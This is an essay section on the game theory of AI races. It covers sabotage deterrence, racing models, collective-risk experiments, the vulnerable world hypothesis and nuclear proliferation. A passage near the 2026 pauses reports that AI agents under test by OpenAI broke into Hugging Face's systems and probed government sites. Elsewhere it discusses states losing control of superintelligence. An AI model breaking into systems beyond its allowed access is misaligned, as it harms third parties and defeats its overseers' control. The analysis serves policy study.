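Rehman and colleagues doubt that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a determined state. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and expects sabotage to stop four projects out of five. If sabotage would leave it no worse off than giving up, it has a one in five chance of gaining 100 and nothing to lose by trying. To deter it, sabotage would have to leave it at least 25 worse off than giving up.

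Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if a rival went ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose a less alarming way of developing AI. If it ignored every warning, other states would know that it was hostile and could justify stronger measures. They do not think a state that expected this response would persist whatever the consequences.

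Stronger measures punish defiance more heavily, but they also bring both sides closer to war. Mazarr does not find the final threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked and then be able to prevent the attack. If sabotage only delayed a project, rivals would have to repeat it, and the risk of war would accumulate. Ten rounds with a 2 per cent risk each would carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent.

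Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement with better inspections. They argue that wary governments would not accept limits on AI without some way to detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage would provide one.

The case for sabotage also depends on how much a lead in AI would be worth. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They don't have to prove that it would, because, as the earlier example showed, a state may prefer war if it sees even a modest chance that being overtaken will be fatal.

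Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore encourage one state to race and its rival to attack. *The Manhattan Trap*, a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A RAND mathematical model examines the decision to accelerate towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. In that model, states weigh the advantage they expect from being first against the risks they perceive, so their decisions depend as much on their beliefs about AI as on its actual capabilities.

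According to Mazarr, neither government yet seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American leaders assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, an official American policy of threatening Chinese projects might create the fear it is meant to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that analysts in both countries already understand the stakes, and that both countries' intelligence services will prepare for sabotage whatever the official policy is.

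### Should AI projects be able to survive an attack?

The two camps disagree most sharply about protection. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to gain by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want an AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when each side felt safer once its weapons could survive a first strike. Mazarr says MAIM reverses this logic by basing stability on the ability to strike first.

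Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the situation under their scheme would become dangerously unstable if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because a missile attack would then be the only remaining threat.

The comparison with nuclear weapons only partly supports Mazarr. A missile in a hardened silo lets its owner retaliate but does not make the owner stronger every month, as a protected AI project might. Protection would remove the rival's hope of stopping the project with limited force, but not its fear of what the project will produce. Whether that fear leads to war depends on whether the rival expects to keep a reliable means of retaliation. It could tolerate falling behind in AI if its nuclear submarines would still be safe from a state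 with superintelligence. If it expected to lose them, protected data centres would give it a reason to use more force.

Building the protection could also provoke an attack. Moving a large AI industry into dispersed or underground sites would take years, and a rival that expected to lose its last chance to stop a project would have reason to attack before the work was finished. Mazarr would try to reassure the rival with greater openness and a formal commitment not to attack its AI projects, though he accepts that promises between the United States and China would not be enough alone.

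His proposal is more plausible if he is also right that AI will advance in many small, uneven steps. In the five-period example, the two states stayed at peace through a complete reversal of power because the reversal took four steps and the declining side could still defend its share after each one. If recursive self-improvement put one state far ahead within a few months, they would have no time to bargain step by step.

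## Why do rivals race with a technology that could destroy them all?

States might attack a rival's data centres because they fear what the rival will build there. But rivals can also ruin each other without any attack, if the technology they are competing to build is dangerous. In a technology race, rivals compete to build a technology first, and moving faster raises the risk of catastrophe. The winner takes most of the benefit, while a catastrophe would harm the winner, the loser and everyone who never took part.

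### One race, three games

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 for winning and the other gets −50. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A catastrophe gives each −200, and its probability is *r* if one side races and 2*r* if both do.

If one side races alone, it can expect (1 − *r*) × 100 − *r* × 200 = 100 − 300*r*, and the side that holds back can expect −50 − 150*r*. If both race, each can expect 25 − 450*r*.

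| Risk from one racer (*r*) | Race, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back | Race, rival races | Hold back, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 50 | −20 | −65 |
| 20% | 40 | 50 | −65 | −80 |
| 30% | 10 | 50 | −110 | −95 |

When *r* is below one sixth, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between one sixth and one quarter, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to, so the game is a stag hunt. Above one quarter, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

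In the stag hunt, restraint becomes the better choice once a side is confident enough that its rival will hold back. The formula for that threshold, given in the first section, simplifies here to 3 − 12*r*, where *r* is the risk. A side needs to be 96 per cent confident at a risk of 17 per cent, 60 per cent confident at 20 per cent, and only 12 per cent confident at 24 per cent.

Catastrophe is most likely when the technology is moderately dangerous. If *r* is 10 per cent, both sides race and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent if distrust leads both to race. At 30 per cent, neither side races and the chance is zero. Safety research that cut *r* from 30 to 15 per cent would therefore raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 30 per cent, because both sides would then think racing worthwhile.

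### When the rivals disagree about the danger

Nobody knows *r* for a technology that does not exist yet, so each side has to act on its own estimate. Suppose A puts the risk at 10 per cent and races, while B puts it at 30 per cent and holds back. B still thinks the world faces a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, because holding back does not remove the danger that A creates. If B's estimate were 20 per cent, B would race too, because at that risk it would rather race than lose to a rival that is sure to race.

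Two sides that both put the risk at 20 per cent can also race if each thinks the other puts it at 10 per cent. Telling each other how worried they are may not help, because a side that thinks the danger is small also has a reason to say it is worried, to get its rival to slow down.

Experts disagree about how large the risk is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If governments and companies are as divided as the researchers, some may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma while others think racing is irrational.

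### How much safety will a racer give up?

Real competitors can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

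If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s* and the other team is behind by *g*. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore try to overtake if *s* is above *g*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

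Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability (*µ*) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
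| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, although they can make it safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The race also becomes more dangerous when skipping precautions matters more relative to skill, as in the last row.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that it would.

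But the result that a race between two bitter enemies is most dangerous when everyone's capabilities are known depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Its *decisiveness* parameter measures how reliably a lead in performance leads to victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

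When capabilities are public, rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. Openness is therefore most dangerous when both sides know what to build and how to build it.

The paper also considers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. A state's own precautions then protect it less, because some of the danger comes from its rival. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each cuts its safety by up to 45 per cent if the loser's tests matter as much as the winner's.

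In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had about 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might have taken fewer risks if the Soviet Union had really been that far ahead and its leaders had proved it.

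A mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, as it did in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the project from the start, but Germany was nowhere near having one. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. The work continued even after the physicist Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and they went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some still worried.

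### Laggards and safety research

In these models, each side chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows at an unpredictable rate, so a state that is behind may catch up.

In this model, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with what it has, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Catching up would then make it more careful, because it could compete with a version it understood better.

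This complicates the case for slowing a rival down. American export controls on advanced chips are partly meant to keep China behind in AI. In the model, the controls could make a race safer by leaving China too far behind to compete, or more dangerous by leaving it just close enough to risk a hasty attempt. We can't use the model to determine which, since nobody has measured the enmity or the chance that such an attempt would succeed.

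Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire, as in the first example, because states may deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone once it is somewhat safer. This can happen only if the danger was holding at least one side back. If both sides would deploy the most powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

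A common argument for racing is that someone else will build the technology if we do not. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes versions of this argument to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others, and points out that it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is better whatever the rival does, there is no point in offering to stop.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the argument's own assumptions undermine it. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project, as discussed in the last section. A system able to overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government. A state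 that understood these risks would want to build superintelligence only if it thought its rival would.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

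That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Within the trust dilemma in the example at the start of this section, the confidence a state needs rises from almost nothing to near certainty as *r* falls from 25 to 17 per cent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their argument therefore shows that a state that shares their assumptions about military power should worry about winning, but not that it should worry enough to leave the prisoner's dilemma.

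The RAND model mentioned in the last section, from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has a similar dividing line. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), mutual restraint becomes stable in that model when the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. Both sides of the debate may understand the game theory and disagree only about the payoffs.

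### Racing against a reckless or malign rival

The strongest reasons to race concern what the rival would do if it won. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it does not build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and that this would be equally disastrous whether or not China could control it. A government that cared only about its own survival would race, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

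Fear of a malign rival also changes the payoffs in the first example. Suppose losing the race is as bad as catastrophe, −200 instead of −50. If *r* is 30 per cent and the rival races, a side's expected payoff is −140 if it races and −200 if it holds back. With the original payoffs, holding back was better at that level of risk whatever the rival did. Now it is better only if the side is at least 60 per cent confident that the rival will hold back too.

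When the rival is careless rather than malign, a careful side can make everyone safer by racing. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 10 per cent if the careful side wins and 40 per cent if the careless side does. If the careful side stays out, the risk is 40 per cent. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 25 per cent.

This assumes the careful side can race and remain careful. If the added competition raised the two risks to 25 and 60 per cent, the overall danger would be 42.5 per cent, slightly more than if the careful side had stayed out. Each side may also think it is the careful one, although at least one of them would be wrong. Both would then enter the race to protect the world from the other.

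### Does a worse catastrophe make racers stop?

Models from 2025 and 2026 give opposite answers, and the difference comes mostly from what each assumes would happen if one side held back.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes this risk but makes winning less likely. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*. The following results assume that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything, and that capability largely decides who wins. Under their formulas, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

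More uncertainty about who would win lowers these thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in another case. Unequal states can behave differently from each other. If the stronger state would win 90 per cent of the time when both race, and *C* is 2, it pauses whatever its rival does, while the weaker state races because a gamble is its best chance.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and its system is then certain to be safe. The loss of humanity's future could easily be more than nine times as bad as a victory is good, so a pause on these terms seems an easy choice. A real moratorium would be harder to choose, because states would give up the prize for as long as it lasted, and nobody knows whether the extra time would be enough to solve the safety problem.

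Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of AI safety institutes. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a government's concern can also fall. Some of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

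Tan reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse shared catastrophe does not deter racers at all. Suppose a developer believes that if it does not deploy a dangerous system, its rival will do so at once. Either system would cause a catastrophe with probability *q*, and the harm to everyone would be *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth *V* to the side that deploys first and *S* to the other. Deploying first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*. The term *qD* is the same in both, so the developer compares only *V* with *S*, however large *D* is.

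The algebra is right, but it applies only if one side's restraint cannot make a catastrophe less likely. That may be true in the last days of a close race between two determined rivals, but not if the rival would also wait or would take longer to succeed, or if two racers together create more danger than one. Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing between states deciding whether to start a race and states already in one. How far AI developers have moved from the first situation to the second is a matter of judgement.

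Tan suggests changing the two terms that do not cancel. Sharing the prize brings *S* closer to *V*. Liability makes the side that deploys pay for a disaster, on top of what it suffers with everyone else. If *V* is 100, *S* is 0 and *q* is 20 per cent, being first is worth 80 more than waiting, so an extra penalty of more than 400 would remove the incentive to go first. Tan accepts that no court could collect after an extinction, but argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers who cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

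### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that watch each other and continually choose how fast to improve their AI, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms can improve their AI. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what is known to be safe, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits and ignore harm to the public.

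Suppose profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both firms raced, and by 2 per cent if both kept exactly to the pace of safety research. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, keeping pace is worth 12.5 times current annual profits to each firm. If racing carries a constant 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, it is worth 14.3 times annual profits, so both firms would rather race. If the risk is 3 per cent, racing is worth 11.1 times annual profits, so both would rather keep pace.

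A firm might still be tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but mutual racing without limit is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour keeping pace, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could.

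Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. When firms can react, visibility can help, because a firm has less reason to try to pull ahead if it knows its rival would notice. This second case seems more relevant to AI companies, which improve their models over months or years, though it may not be if one last step would decide the race.

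The model leaves out uncertainty, which matters a great deal in practice. In the model, both firms know where the limit of safety is and how fast the danger grows beyond it. Experiments suggest that people cooperate much less well when they lack such knowledge.

### Shared catastrophe in the laboratory

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

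Each student's fair share of the target was €20. When the risk was 90 per cent, a student who paid that share in a successful group kept €20, while students in a group that paid nothing would keep only €4 each on average. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. The other five raised about €113 on average, so they paid most of the money needed and still faced the risk. One group in ten succeeded when the risk was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

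Greater danger therefore increased cooperation, as most of the models predict, but half the groups failed even when the danger was obvious and members could see what the others had paid.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), people played a game in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips to keep or contribute, and everyone lost €15 if the group contributed too few. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. They also did well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always suffered the loss.

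With a known threshold, a player whose group was one chip short could save €15 by adding one more. With the uncertain threshold, an extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the giver, while half of each player's chips cost €1 apiece. Each player therefore wanted the group to contribute more but had nothing to gain by personally doing so. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded again if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

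The experiments concern climate change and leave out the prize for winning that drives a technology race. If anything, such a prize should make cooperation harder. The experiments suggest that showing AI developers where the danger begins may do more good than persuading them that a catastrophe would be terrible. A vague warning that the next model might be too powerful gives each company only a small reason to stop, because the danger might just as easily begin with the model after it.

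*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, is closer to the subject but provides less evidence about causes. Players act as governments and leading AI companies, and decide what to develop, what to protect and whom to work with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. It reports that races destabilised the simulated world, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often made international agreements, but these were not always robust.

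These are the impressions of people who ran the games and, in some cases, designed them. The rules made hasty development dangerous, so it is not surprising that racing ended badly. The games are better evidence that people can still race when they understand the danger than that a real race would end the same way.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

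If the leaders of rival companies all say they want to slow down, they may be in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if the others did, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants its rivals to slow down but would keep racing itself. Companies might want a joint slowdown even if there were no danger. In the example at the start of this section, mutual restraint is worth 50 to each side, while a race is worth 25 even when *r* is zero. Critics such as Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

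The companies' promises to act alone are more informative. The news agency ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals learn enough from them to know when a company is pulling ahead.

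Companies had already paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026).

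These pauses count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no competitor ever slows down alone, and, at least over a period of weeks, against Tan's claim that "warning shots" (disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence) will not deter developers. But OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. The incidents also exposed OpenAI to investigations, lawsuits and loss of trust that its rivals would not share. A company that pauses to protect itself from these consequences might still race when the risk falls mainly on everyone else.

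A company's policy on when it would stop development is better evidence of how it sees the race. In February, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more precautions when it is well ahead and fewer when a rival is close.

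The US government has so far declined to slow the race. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did sign a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies, and his government agreed to further talks with China. A president might refuse to slow down because he thinks the danger is small, or because he thinks it is serious but expects China to race regardless. Better evidence about the danger might change his mind in the first case, but in the second he would need evidence about what China would do.

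## What changes as more actors become able to cause a catastrophe?

An agreement between the leaders of a race protects everyone only as long as nobody else can build the same technology. As more governments, companies or individuals become able to build it, the total risk may grow even if none of them is more reckless than the leaders.

Suppose that each actor has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a disaster in any year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* actors, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is

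1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 2 per cent for two actors, 10 per cent for ten and 39 per cent for fifty. For fifty actors to be as safe together as two, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.04 per cent.

Real actors are seldom independent. Suppose fifty companies run copies of the same AI system, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a fatal flaw appears this year. It would appear in every copy at once, so the total risk is still 1 per cent. Uncertainty about how dangerous a technology is also reduces the total risk, but by less. If the technology is equally likely to be harmless or to give each of fifty actors a 2 per cent risk, each actor's risk is 1 per cent on average, but the total is 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for fifty independent risks of 1 per cent.

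Actors also affect each other's behaviour. If fear of so many rivals raised each actor's risk of causing a catastrophe to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of fifty actors would cause one would be 64 per cent. If the threat of punishment cut each actor's risk to 0.2 per cent, that chance would be about 10 per cent.

Newcomers may also be less careful than existing actors. If a hundred laboratories each had a 0.01 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk would be about 1 per cent. A single new group with a 10 per cent yearly risk would add ten times as much.

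### When one optimist is enough

Adding more actors can raise the risk even if they all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

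Suppose publishing would do harm, with a value of −1, and each scientist's estimate of this value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each scientist then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. If each acts on their own estimate, the chance that at least one publishes is 50 per cent with four scientists and 82 per cent with ten. This happens even if no scientist is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on whoever makes the largest error in favour of publishing.

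With five scientists, the chance is 58 per cent if each acts alone, but only 3 per cent if they follow a majority vote. Letting just one of them decide, even if chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, would bring it back to 16 per cent. The vote works this well because the scientists' errors are independent, and it would help less if they shared the same mistaken theory.

People who cannot consult each other can still be more cautious by each asking what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has decided against it. In an example where projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if they estimate the project's value to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1.

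The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty has a value of +1 and each of five states can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will do so by mistake. More actors can therefore make dangerous projects more likely and the agreements that would prevent them harder to reach.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought it would be wrong to leak them. But Bostrom and colleagues add that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on their concession.

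The objection is weaker for irreversible mistakes. Society can benefit from many unauthorised leaks and recover from the bad ones, but no number of good leaks would make up for one that led to extinction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some actors do want to cause harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today. Governments could try to ban the materials or suppress the physics, but both would be extremely difficult, and other scientists would eventually rediscover how to make the bomb.

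Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably settle the most dangerous disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Most such disasters would not be existential catastrophes. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

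He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | How the disaster comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing a little damage | Much worse global warming |
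| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Bostrom argues that stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and would mean giving up enormous benefits, though slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones may help. Changing people's motives would do little against the first type of vulnerability. He suggests that halving the number of would-be mass murderers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for many weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

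General protection would therefore require policing that could stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and global governance that could restrain states. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this surveillance would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

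These remedies could themselves lead to disaster. Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could help a despot prevent any rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Such a permanent dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe. Better policing could also make the second type of vulnerability worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments strong enough to tax and conscript their people.

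Bostrom warns that governments may not be able to wait for clear evidence of a vulnerability before building such a system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, perhaps requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. This would protect against a slow official response, but a future government might still seize the system. Whether it is worth building depends on how likely the vulnerability is compared with the abuse, and we have no good measure of either.

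### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Deterrence requires much less of governments than universal surveillance does. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence could work for new nuclear states as it had for the superpowers. A leader planning a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, but even a careless leader can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. A small arsenal may be enough to deter an attack, because the attacker can't be sure of destroying every weapon. Waltz preferred a slow spread of nuclear weapons to no spread at all, and also to a fast one, because states would need time to get used to them.

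Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in print in the 1990s, replied that organisations, rather than states, handle nuclear weapons. Military organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and sometimes favour preventive war. They may not build forces that can survive an attack unless civilian leaders insist. During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fitted nuclear warheads to most of the test missiles there, then launched another on a test flight because it was already scheduled. Sagan expected some new nuclear states to have weaker civilian control and less money for safety than the United States had.

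Waltz's argument concerns the risk from each nuclear-armed state, which would have to fall quickly to offset the growing number of such states. If the number doubled, halving each state's risk of causing a nuclear war would keep the total about the same. But if the danger comes from quarrels between pairs of states, going from nine states to eighteen would raise the number of pairs from 36 to 153, though many of these would have no quarrel. The risk per pair would then have to fall by more than three quarters. Accidents of the kind Sagan describes also don't become rarer just because leaders are afraid of war.

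Waltz also assumes that a victim would know whom to retaliate against. This is usually a safe assumption for a missile, which a state can track from its launch site, but not for a computer virus or an engineered pathogen.

### Deterrence when nobody knows who attacked

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender sees unreliable evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. Because it gains from punishing the attacker but loses from punishing an innocent party, it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked.

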